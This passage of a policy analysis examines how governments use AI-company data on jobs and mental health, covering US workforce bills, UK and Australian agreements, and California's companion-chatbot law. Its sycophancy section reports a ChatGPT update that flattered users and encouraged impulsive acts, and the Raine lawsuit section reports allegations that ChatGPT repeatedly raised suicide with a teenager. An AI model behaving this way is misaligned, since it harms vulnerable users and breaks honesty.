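The Clarity Act would require employers to give opinions that nobody can easily check, while the Workforce Transparency Act would make it voluntary for AI companies to share records that they already hold and that an auditor could verify. It would make more sense to require the largest AI companies to give BLS standard usage figures and to leave questions of cause to economists. None of the workforce provisions in the five federal proposals would do this. Anthropic asked for mandatory reporting by AI companies in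 June 2026, two months after it backed the voluntary bill.

If reporting were mandatory, officials would have to write definitions that still made sense when the products changed, and companies would have to classify large numbers of private conversations for the government, even if the government saw only the totals. Limiting the rule to a few large companies and a few dozen totals would reduce both problems.

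Data from the two Warner bills would also be difficult to combine. The Clarity Act classifies job losses by industry, and the Workforce Transparency Act classifies AI use by type of task. If coding with AI doubled and software companies left 10,000 jobs unfilled, an economist could not tell from these data whether those were programming jobs. Both bills would need to classify their data by occupation to make that link.

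### Training and benefits

Good data would help workers only if the government could act on it quickly. GovAI doubts that the training pilots, grants and employer tax credits in the bills it reviewed could grow fast enough if AI's effects arrive sooner or are more severe than those of earlier technologies. It also warns that lawmakers could overreact to fears of job loss and misallocate resources.

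The PREPARE Act would order a study of a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program" for displaced workers, modeled partly on federal help for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The department would have two years to publish the study, so if the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the results could arrive as late as January 1, 2029. Congress would then still have to design, pass and fund the program, which would be too late to help someone who lost a job in 2027.

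The study would, however, examine how to decide quickly which workers lost their jobs because of AI, the question that could delay such a program most. The options include approving workers in groups and giving preliminary approval before all the evidence is in. Both would speed up payments but would also send some money to people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

The main new proposal since the July hearing avoids that question. On October 23, Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more types of workers. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26 weeks. Wyden presented the bill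 as preparation for job losses from AI, but workers would not have to prove that AI caused theirs.

Like the automatic triggers that Anthropic proposes, this one would shorten the delay in responding, but its threshold is high. A rise in unemployment from 4.0% to 8.5% would put more than seven million additional people out of work. Longer benefits would also do little for graduates who cannot find a first job, because they have no past earnings to base a normal claim on. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) covered the bill alongside wider concern about layoffs, but the bill's sponsors introduced it only ten weeks before the end of this Congress, and none of them was a Republican.

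### Commissions to advise lawmakers

Three commissions could turn the evidence into proposals. Warner introduced the bipartisan Economy of the Future Commission Act in March 2026 to create one of them, an official commission. His office announced that the commission would develop practical solutions for workers but did not give a date for its report. The commission cannot start unless Congress passes the bill, which will otherwise lapse with the others in January.

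The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce began work in 2026 without needing an act of Congress. Its leaders are Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican speaker of the House. Two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, host it. The commissioners come from business, labor, academia and government. They plan to spend a year writing policy "playbooks" for several possible futures, partly to influence the platforms of presidential candidates. The commission invites donations from foundations, companies and individuals, but its home page does not name any donors. The commission should name them there before it publishes, since readers will want to know whether AI companies helped pay for the advice.

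The task force run by NVIDIA and SCSP has already finished. In its report of December 2, 2026, it asks governments, companies and others to design or carry out its recommendations within 12 to 24 months, or by December 2028 at the latest. According to EconoTimes, the task force proposes paid entry-level residencies, changes to unemployment insurance and special assistance for workers displaced by AI. It also proposes an "AI Prosperity Fund" to help pay for worker support, possibly with revenue from the AI industry, but does not say how much money the fund would need or how the government would raise it. None of the recommendations has confirmed government funding.

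The task force wants the Labor Department to lead a partnership, run by BLS, that combines government, state, business and education records on AI adoption, hiring and wages. More than 16 months earlier, the White House had ordered the department to build something very similar.

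## Agreements between AI companies and governments outside the United States

Britain had an agreement covering usage data well before the US Labor Department did. On February 13, 2025, three days after Anthropic published its first Economic Index report, Dario Amodei signed a memorandum of understanding with Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Britain has since signed memorandums with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Australia has signed one with Anthropic. None of the four memorandums legally requires a company to hand over data.

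Britain has also set up a government institute to study AI's economic effects. But the main British assessment of AI and jobs so far draws much more on official statistics and academic studies than on anything the companies promised.

### What the companies promised

Most of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns the use of Claude in public services. The two sides also intend to explore four other subjects, the last of which is economic data, labelled "situational awareness". They plan to use the Economic Index to learn how AI is entering the economy and to help citizens "thrive" in it. The memorandum does not promise separate figures for Britain or set a schedule.

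Anthropic also put public services first when it announced the agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal would use the index but was not exclusive. Anyone can download the index data, so the clause gave Britain little that other governments lacked, unless Anthropic privately agreed to provide more.

OpenAI promised less in the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, which the UK government published in July 2025. The memorandum does not mention usage data or research on jobs, and its section on exchanging information covers only what models can do and the security risks they pose. OpenAI already had a chief economist and a research team, so it could have offered some data or research of this kind.

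Google DeepMind's agreement followed in December. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will exchange technical information with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The information is meant to cover "economic effects" as well as security risks. The agreement runs for 36 months, so the exchange should last until about December 2028 if both sides keep to it.

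Australia's memorandum is the most specific about which parts of the economy to study. It calls for using the Economic Index to examine AI's economic and social effects, especially in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services (Australian Government, 2026). Anthropic used firmer language in its announcement, writing that it "will share" index data with the government. The government wrote in its own summary that it expects the company to help study AI's economic impacts.

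The index suits some of these industries poorly. Its data would include a geologist who asks Claude to write up a survey, but not a truck driver who loses a job to a driverless truck. It suits banking and insurance better, because much of the work there is reading, writing and calculation.

| Agreement | Economic or social data | Findings published under it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Anthropic, February 2025 | Use of the Economic Index to study AI's place in the economy | None known |
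| Britain and OpenAI, July 2025 | Not mentioned | – |
| Britain and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Information on "economic effects" for AISI | None known |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of the index, with special attention to four industries | None known |

### Britain's Future of Work Unit

The Pissarides Review was a three-year research program on work and wellbeing, hosted by the Institute for the Future of Work. In January 2025, it recommended that Britain create a unit for the future of work at the center of government. The government launched its AI and the Future of Work Unit on January 28, 2026.

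According to *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (Markson, 2026), the unit's job was to research and monitor AI's effects on the economy and give timely advice on when new policies should start. A panel of outside experts would advise the unit. Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and Future of Work panel* names the economists Daniel Susskind and Diane Coyle, Abigail Gilbert of IFOW, Naomi Weir of the employers' group CBI, and Clancy, who leads the trade union Prospect. By comparison, the US Labor Department's hub had no union among its 41 founding partners.

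Ministers soon overstated the unit's progress. On February 25, Lord Leong told the House of Lords that it "monitors labour market impacts in real time", according to Hansard's *AI* (2026), part of Parliament's official record. Four weeks earlier, the unit had published a list of what it wanted to monitor and said the specific measures were still being developed.

That list appeared in the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), which came out on the day of the launch. The assessment cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could do or improve, compared with about 60% in the United States. Britain's figure is higher because services make up so much of its economy. About half of the exposed workers are in jobs where AI seems more likely to help them than to replace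 them, for example because the work involves personal responsibility or mistakes would be serious.

The footnotes make it possible to separate what came from companies from what the state had measured itself. The main evidence on use and employment was:

| Who produced it | Evidence | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People use AI agents to automate work more often than they use chatbots that way | April 2025 |
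| OpenAI | The best model matched or beat human experts on nearly half of more than 1,300 work tasks | October 2025 |
| Office for National Statistics (ONS) | About one firm in five uses AI or plans to | July 2025 |
| Technology department | The number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming fell by 44% in a year | Data for 2024 |
| ONS and the tax authority | Hospitality, which is not very exposed to AI, accounted for 53% of job losses from October 2024 to August 2025 | October 2025 |
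| King's College London | Job postings fell by 3.9% for each standard deviation of exposure to AI | December 2025 |
| McKinsey, a consultancy | Job advertisements fell by 38% in highly exposed occupations and 21% in the least exposed | July 2025 |

The companies' evidence is about what AI can do and how people use it. All the evidence about jobs comes from the state, academics or consultants. The official figures helped to prevent AI from being wrongly blamed for recent job losses, because they showed that most of the losses were in an industry where AI could hardly be the cause.

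The Anthropic study that the assessment cites, on programming, had been public for nine months, longer than the ONS survey. Anthropic had released full Economic Index reports in September 2025 and on January 15, 2026, but the assessment cites neither. The January report may have come too late for officials to use, but they had four months to read the September one. The officials who wrote Britain's first assessment did not benefit from the index's speed, although a minister had signed an agreement to use the index eleven months earlier.

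The unit judged that the data were consistent with AI reducing hiring but did not prove it, since occupations exposed to AI may also be more sensitive to interest rates and the business cycle. In the King's College London study, job postings returned to their original level after about 20 months, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of jobs. The assessment also cites a study of detailed Danish records that found no measurable effect of AI adoption on workers' earnings or hours.

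A few days later, in February, a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which came to a similar view. It found no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. The agreement between the two is probably not strong confirmation, because few good studies existed and reviewers had to rely on much the same ones.

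### The AI Economics Institute

On June 8, 2026, less than five months after launching the unit, the UK government merged it into a larger body, the AI Economics Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes a joint organization of the Treasury and the technology department, modeled on AISI. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT. The Treasury's involvement could matter a great deal because findings about jobs will reach the officials who decide how much money is available to respond.

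The institute started with three sources of company data. It took over the unit's arrangement with LinkedIn, which gives it data on skills and the labor market. More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, agreed to share how they use AI at work and support their staff. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft promised in a joint statement to share "insights about AI use and adoption throughout the UK economy".

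The joint statement includes OpenAI, whose 2025 memorandum left out economic data. But the four companies promise to share insights partly by building on data and analysis that they have "already published", and the statement does not mention any specific unpublished dataset. The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), which sets out the institute's research plan, lists private data on model usage among the gaps the institute will explore ways to fill, so access to such data was still an aim sixteen months after the agreement with Anthropic.

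The institute plans to look for ways to link private data with public records, which none of the companies can do alone. Researchers proposed something similar for the US Labor Department's hub. The institute is working with the ONS and the tax authority on what they can release. It also plans to give government departments dashboards that show AI's spread and its effects on different regions and groups.

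The public may see less of this than officials do. The institute will publish "selected analysis externally where it supports open debate", so the government will choose what to release. Officials would at least know about the unpublished studies, which is better than relying on a company's own selection. Members of Parliament and trade unions, who are the most likely to object if a minister ignored an unwelcome result, would not know about them.

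On July 8, three ministers gave evidence to the Commons Business and Trade Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The Labour MP Justin Madders complained that the Future of Work Unit had released little information since January and asked how many people worked there. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, offered to send the number in writing. He said the institute was still recruiting and had made its "first significant publication" a few weeks earlier, using data from private providers.

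Narayan told the committee that Britain showed no sign of a net loss of jobs from AI and no systematic pattern by age, gender or place. He said he based this on this publication but gave no title for it, so the MPs had no easy way to check its methods. The two papers that the government issued on June 8 set out plans and contain no new findings on jobs. A national average can hide changes in a single occupation, such as the fall in the number of young programmers that the unit had reported in January.

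The government had promised to form a working group with the four AI companies by the end of June. Narayan did not mention the group when he described the institute eight days after that deadline, and it is not publicly clear whether the group has met.

### Running tests or reading summaries

AISI offers a different way to learn about AI's effects because its researchers can test the models themselves. In December 2025, it signed a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind. Isaac and Larter (2025) explain in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the two organizations will simulate real tasks from different working environments. Experts will check and score the tasks, and researchers will then sort them by features such as complexity and how well they represent real work. The work is meant to help predict long-term effects on the labor market.

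At an insurance company, for example, researchers might give a model invented claims, some simple and some with missing documents or signs of fraud. If the model handled only the simple ones, the company might still need experienced clerks but have less work for beginners. The exposure scores from 2023 are based on judgments about tasks like these, and usage data show only what customers have already tried. A test like this could reveal a new ability before many firms had begun to use it.

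The agreement also covers social effects. The researchers plan to study models that follow instructions correctly but still act against a person's wellbeing. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* promises shared data and joint publications, but no results from the work on jobs appear to be public yet.

A government that runs its own tests can choose the questions and repeat them on every new model. Under its memorandum, Australia would instead use an index for which Anthropic chooses the questions and categories. Australia also plans joint evaluations with Anthropic, but those concern safety.

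With access to a model, AISI can test what it can do, but not how British firms use it. The ONS can ask firms whether they use AI, but only the AI companies can see, from their logs, which tasks people give it. So even Britain, with its unusual capacity for testing, depends on company summaries for the evidence closest to everyday work.

AISI's access to models is voluntary. Narayan told MPs that Britain was the only country outside the United States able to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had achieved this through expertise rather than law. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, objected that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had produced only interim results on two Anthropic models because it had so little time. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate them and offered to send further details.

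The tests continue, according to a government answer of December 3 in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But the same committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned on November 18 in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release. It recommended legislation and listed the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in Britain's safety rules.

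The committee soon ran into a similar problem when its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic on November 27 for the full version of a report by METR on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic refused on December 4, because the redacted parts could help its competitors. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts on the company's behalf that withholding them makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), replying the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asks for a confidential copy by December 11 and argues that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee.

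A committee that asked for unpublished figures on how British firms use Claude could get the same answer, although the METR report is not about employment in the wider economy. Usage figures are commercially sensitive too, and the memorandum gives Parliament no right to them.

The European Union has binding rules for the most capable models, but its code of practice includes no request for employment data from companies, and no EU body is publicly known to receive such data regularly. EU officials have more legal power over these companies than British officials do, but no clear way to use it to learn about jobs. British officials can at least ask the companies for figures through a working group, if it meets.

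### Is Britain prepared?

Alex Sobel, who chairs the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights, said of AI that "At present we are unprepared to deal with its consequences" in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee wants a new law and a single AI regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to redress. The report also discusses work, including software that flags employees for disciplinary action without good reason, but Sobel's warning was about AI's consequences in general and was not a finding about mass unemployment.

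The Business and Trade Committee has come closer to that subject. Between April and July 2026, it questioned employers, unions, researchers and ministers for its inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*. By early November, it had not published a report on the workforce. *Guardrails for growth* uses some of the evidence from those hearings, but its ten gaps all concern safety. Parliament has therefore not yet judged whether the government could cope with large job losses.

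The government has at least begun to gather evidence on one effect that company data would probably miss. On the day of the July hearing, it opened a consultation on how employers use technology to monitor workers and make decisions about them. The options range from guidance to regulation.

The UK government's response to job losses consists mostly of training. In late August, an MP asked what the Department for Work and Pensions was doing about workers displaced by AI. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), lists the new institute, free AI training for every adult, AI training for more than 400,000 young people, and apprenticeships and work placements that are still in development. The government hopes to train 10 million workers by 2030.

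The reply cites no finding from the institute or an AI company as the reason for these measures. Most people could benefit from learning to use AI whatever happens to employment, so the government did not need to wait for better data. But a clerk who loses their job may need income while retraining for a different occupation, and none of the listed measures would automatically provide it if the institute's figures got worse.

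## ChatGPT, emotional distress and the laws on companion chatbots

Governments have moved faster on chatbots and mental health than on AI and jobs. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on emotional use of ChatGPT in March 2025. By mid-October, California had enacted SB 243, a law on *companion chatbots*, which are AI systems that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Legislators took little from that research. A teenager's death partly inspired their bill, and most of the evidence they cited came from the press.

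| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 21 | OpenAI and MIT publish two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT |
| April 8 | A California Senate committee hears SB 243 |
| April 25 | OpenAI releases an over-agreeable version of ChatGPT, which it starts to withdraw on April 28 |
| June 3 | The California Senate passes SB 243 by 28 votes to 5 |
| August 26 | The parents of Adam Raine sue OpenAI over his death |
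| September 10 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to answer questions about their chatbots; the California Assembly passes SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 |
| September 11 | The California Senate accepts the Assembly's changes by 33 votes to 3 |
| September 16 | Bereaved parents testify at a US Senate hearing |
| October 13 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 243 |
| October 27 | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of severe distress |

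The California Legislature last voted on Senate Bill 243 on September 11 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025), and the governor approved it on October 13 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). OpenAI published its estimates two weeks later, too late to influence the law.

### The March 2025 studies

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both studies. In the first, OpenAI used a language model to search more than three million conversations for emotional content, without anyone reading them. The model checked whether each conversation touched on loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use or dependence. If a conversation did, the model looked for related signs from a list of 20, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

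The researchers focused on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of these users with "power users", who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages. Every sign was more common in power users' conversations, and pet names were more than twice as common.

But emotional use was rare even among power users. The team followed about 6,000 of them, and the typical user showed most signs in fewer than 1% of conversations, if at all. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of these users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all ChatGPT users would hide this group almost completely.

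In the second study, a randomized trial, researchers asked 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. Each person got one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of task (personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic). That made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, social contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

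On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but socialized less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

The results of the comparison between groups changed after March. Phang and his colleagues reported that people with either voice version did better than those with text, once the analysis accounted for how long they had used the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revised account of the trial, reported no significant effects from the version or the type of conversation. Because the researchers had assigned both at random, this comparison was the trial's best test of cause and effect, but it did not establish that either one helped or harmed people.

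People who chose to use the chatbot more still tended to have worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact over the month was –0.217, where 0 means no relationship and –1 a perfect inverse one. Usage time therefore accounts for about 5% (the square of –0.217) of the variation in that change between participants.

Heavy use may still not be the cause. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not account for this, because the breakup happened later. The participants were also light users. They averaged just over five minutes a day, and none averaged half an hour, so the trial shows little about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

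Neither study estimated how many users were suicidal or psychotic. The largest age group in the trial was 31 to 40, whereas much of California's law concerns minors. A legislator who read both papers would have learned that emotional dependence was concentrated in a small group, but not how many people were in danger or whether ChatGPT was the cause.

### The over-agreeable update

Five weeks after the studies came out, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This tendency to please is called sycophancy. OpenAI thought several changes had together caused it, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

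Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The company began to withdraw it three days after finishing the rollout.

OpenAI admitted that it had no specific test for sycophancy and had not yet included its research on emotional reliance in its pre-release checks. The company could use this research without waiting for publication, but it had no formal way to consider it when deciding whether to release a model. Complaints and other signals from users led to changes within days.

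### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they claim that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users of the danger.

The lawsuit made public one side's claims about what OpenAI's systems recorded about one person and what the company then did. Studies based on totals, like those from March, cannot provide this information. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its replies to Adam, about six times as often as he had, and that OpenAI's own systems had identified 377 messages with self-harm content. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint argued that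 OpenAI had the technology to stop such conversations or send them to a human reviewer but had not used it.

OpenAI responded the same day in *Helping people when they need it most*, acknowledging that its safeguards had sometimes failed, for instance because the software that blocks harmful content had underestimated how serious a message was. A week later, the company announced a 120-day plan. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the plan included sending some conversations with people in acute distress to a more careful model and getting advice from more than 90 physicians.

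Within 38 days of the lawsuit, by October 3, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that the company had already said, when it launched GPT-5 in August, that it was developing better tests for emotional distress. Some of the work therefore began before the lawsuit, which probably sped it up.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

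About two weeks after the lawsuit, the FTC, which protects US consumers, ordered seven AI chatbot companies to provide information. It used Section 6(b) of its founding law, which lets it do this without accusing them of breaking any rule. PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* reports that the orders, dated September 10, gave the companies 45 days to describe their safety practices, their handling of data and possible harm to children and teenagers.

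Public attention was only one reason. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of how companion bots affect children's mental health, according to *AI companion bots* (2025), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper.

The inquiry lets the government compel companies to answer, which the Labor Department's hub does not. If the FTC served the orders on the day it dated them, replies were due around October 25, two days before OpenAI published its estimates. No public evidence connects the orders to the estimates, but OpenAI would have had to gather much of the same information for both.

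The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the inquiry by early December 2026. This is not unusual. An earlier inquiry of the same kind, into social media and video companies, took from December 2020 to September 2024 to produce a report. The FTC's compulsory powers gave it a right to the data within weeks, but the public and other parts of government may wait years for the results.

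### The evidence behind SB 243

California's bill was well under way before the Raines sued. *Companion chatbots* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covers a version dated March 28 that the committee heard on April 8. StateScoop reported that Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in 2024, partly inspired the bill. He had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. StateScoop's report also described the MIT research, so some legislators may have learned of it there.

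The fullest public record of the evidence is *Companion chatbots* (2025), a 14-page analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on July 8. Eleven of its 21 footnotes cite newspapers, magazines or broadcasters, and four cite academic papers. The analysis discusses the deaths of Setzer and a Belgian man, a Texas family's claim that a chatbot had encouraged their son to harm himself, and OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update.

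The analysis seems to mention the March trial in only one sentence. It cites a Scientific American article about a "survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users" in which the few who used it as a companion reported more loneliness and less social interaction. If this is the trial, the committee's staff called an experiment a survey and left out that OpenAI had helped run it. They also did not mention that loneliness might have led people to use ChatGPT more.

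Other research had a clearer role. To explain why a chatbot might encourage dangerous behavior, the analysis cites a 2023 paper on sycophancy led by researchers at Anthropic. It also describes an experiment in which a chatbot trained to please its users told an imaginary recovering addict to take methamphetamine. The committee used both to argue that the problem came from how companies train these systems, and could therefore affect ChatGPT as well as products sold as companions.

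Trade groups objected that annual reports and outside audits would be expensive. The committee had not seen the companies' data, but it replied in its analysis that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect self-harm, so it was "reasonable to assume" they already counted how often this happened. OpenAI's estimates, released later, in October, showed that the company could produce such numbers.

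In July, Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that supported the bill, released a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Government Technology reports that 72% had used an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and a third used them for social interaction and relationships. The survey gave a better idea than the March studies of how many minors the bill might affect.

Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, told colleagues about Adam's death in a letter dated August 27, the day after the Raine lawsuit (California State Senate, 2025). Staff then added the case to their analysis for the full Assembly, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), which kept the sentence about a survey. *SB 243* stated as fact the allegation that ChatGPT had coached a teenager to take his own life.

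Opposition in the Senate fell from five votes in June to three in September. The lawsuit may have helped, but legislators had also made the bill easier for companies to accept.

### What companies have to report

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report every year to the Office of Suicide Prevention in the state's Department of Public Health, and the office will post the data on its website.

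The final reporting duty is much weaker than the one the Assembly committee considered:

| Subject | Bill in July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Users in danger | How often the operator detected suicidal thoughts | How often it referred users to a crisis service |
| The chatbot's behavior | How often the chatbot brought up suicide | The operator's procedures for preventing this |
| Checks by outsiders | Regular independent audits, with a public summary | None |
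| Features that encourage heavy use | Reasonable steps to prevent them | No rule |
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | Every three hours for known minors; for others, a notice if a reasonable person could be misled |

Counting referrals can make a careless company look good. Suppose 10,000 users of each of two chatbots express suicidal thoughts. The first chatbot recognizes 9,000 of them and refers each one to a helpline, while the second does the same for only 3,000. Someone comparing the two reports could easily conclude that the second had fewer users in crisis. The July version would not have solved this completely, because a company can count only the cases it detects, but the audits might have revealed how many it missed.

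The law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. It does not define those methods or require companies to report how many people they find having such thoughts, so two companies could use different methods and publish figures that aren't comparable.

The data will also be old, because each report covers the previous calendar year. A referral made on January 1, 2026, will reach the state at least 18 months later, and one made on December 31 at least six months later. The Department of Public Health told legislators that its existing employees could handle the reports, so a lack of staff can't explain the wait.

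Enforcement relies largely on private lawsuits. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. This gives companies a reason to maintain their crisis procedures, but a late or misleading report to the state would rarely cause an injury that anyone could prove.

The law applies to systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Trade groups wanted general-purpose models left out, but the Assembly committee thought it essential to include them. People use ChatGPT for more than the exempt purposes, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that the law doesn't cover it.

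### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users who show possible signs of three problems in a typical week. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at the time, which makes it possible to convert the percentages into people:

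| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The total must be between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and just under 3 million, if they do not overlap. The total over a whole year would be higher, because different people go through a crisis in different weeks.

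To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, asked mental health experts to review them and used automated systems to look for matching conversations. The guide for emotional reliance drew on the company's research from March, so that research did contribute to these numbers.

Rare problems are hard to count in this way. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million users are in danger, and that the system finds 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would then flag 1,899 people, almost twice the true number, and more than half of them would not be in danger. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. Its announcement does not give the error rates, so outsiders cannot correct the estimates or tell whether they are too high or too low.

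The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night, and some may get useful help. OpenAI gave no earlier figures, so nobody could check whether signs of distress had increased while the over-agreeable update was in use. The announcement has no breakdown by age or country, so a state could not use the worldwide percentage to work out how many more counselors its crisis line would need.

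OpenAI presented the estimates together with a remedy, the approach its strategy chief favored in the dispute over its economic research. It reported that the October update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. In a separate test on conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o. Clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The company chose the test conversations because they were difficult, so the results do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

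### Further laws and bills

The US Senate hearing of September 16 came too late to affect the California legislature's votes. Senator Josh Hawley, who later introduced the Clarity Act on AI and jobs, chaired the hearing, and Adam Raine's father and Sewell Setzer's mother were among those who testified. On October 28, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. OpenAI had published its estimates only the day before, so the senators must have drafted the bill without them.

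New York acted before California. Its 2025 budget legislation required AI companions, starting in November 2025, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The legislature passed more chatbot rules in 2026.

In January 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered SB 300, which would strengthen California's new law. Padilla also introduced SB 1119, a broader bill on children's safety. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes it as an attempt to regulate companion chatbots comprehensively where children are concerned. According to the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026), SB 1119 passed its first two committees in April with no votes against, while a related bill, AB 2023, passed an Assembly committee by 13 votes to 2. SB 1119 then passed the Senate and reached the Assembly's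 privacy committee.

These were the first California bills for which legislators could have used OpenAI's estimates from the start. The estimates will become less useful as they age, because no law requires OpenAI to update them. The company warned that its methods would change and that later figures might not be comparable. It promised to include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies in its standard safety tests for future models, but those tests measure how a model responds, not how many users are in distress.

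### Lawsuits, the press and research

There is a strong case that lawsuits and the press, rather than research, prompted lawmakers and OpenAI to act. Setzer's death helped inspire SB 243, the Assembly committee learned about most of the harm from journalists, and OpenAI announced changes on the day the Raines sued. The committee's analysis had only one sentence on the March trial's finding that heavy use was linked to loneliness, and the bill would probably have been the same without that finding.

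Lawsuits also have practical advantages over studies. A complaint names a victim and a company, and it can quote conversations that researchers working with anonymous totals never see. The company has to answer it, whereas a government can ignore a paper. But a few cases cannot show how common a problem is, and those that reach court may be unusual. Only OpenAI could estimate how many of its users showed signs of suicidal planning, and it produced its figure of more than a million a week after California had decided what to require.

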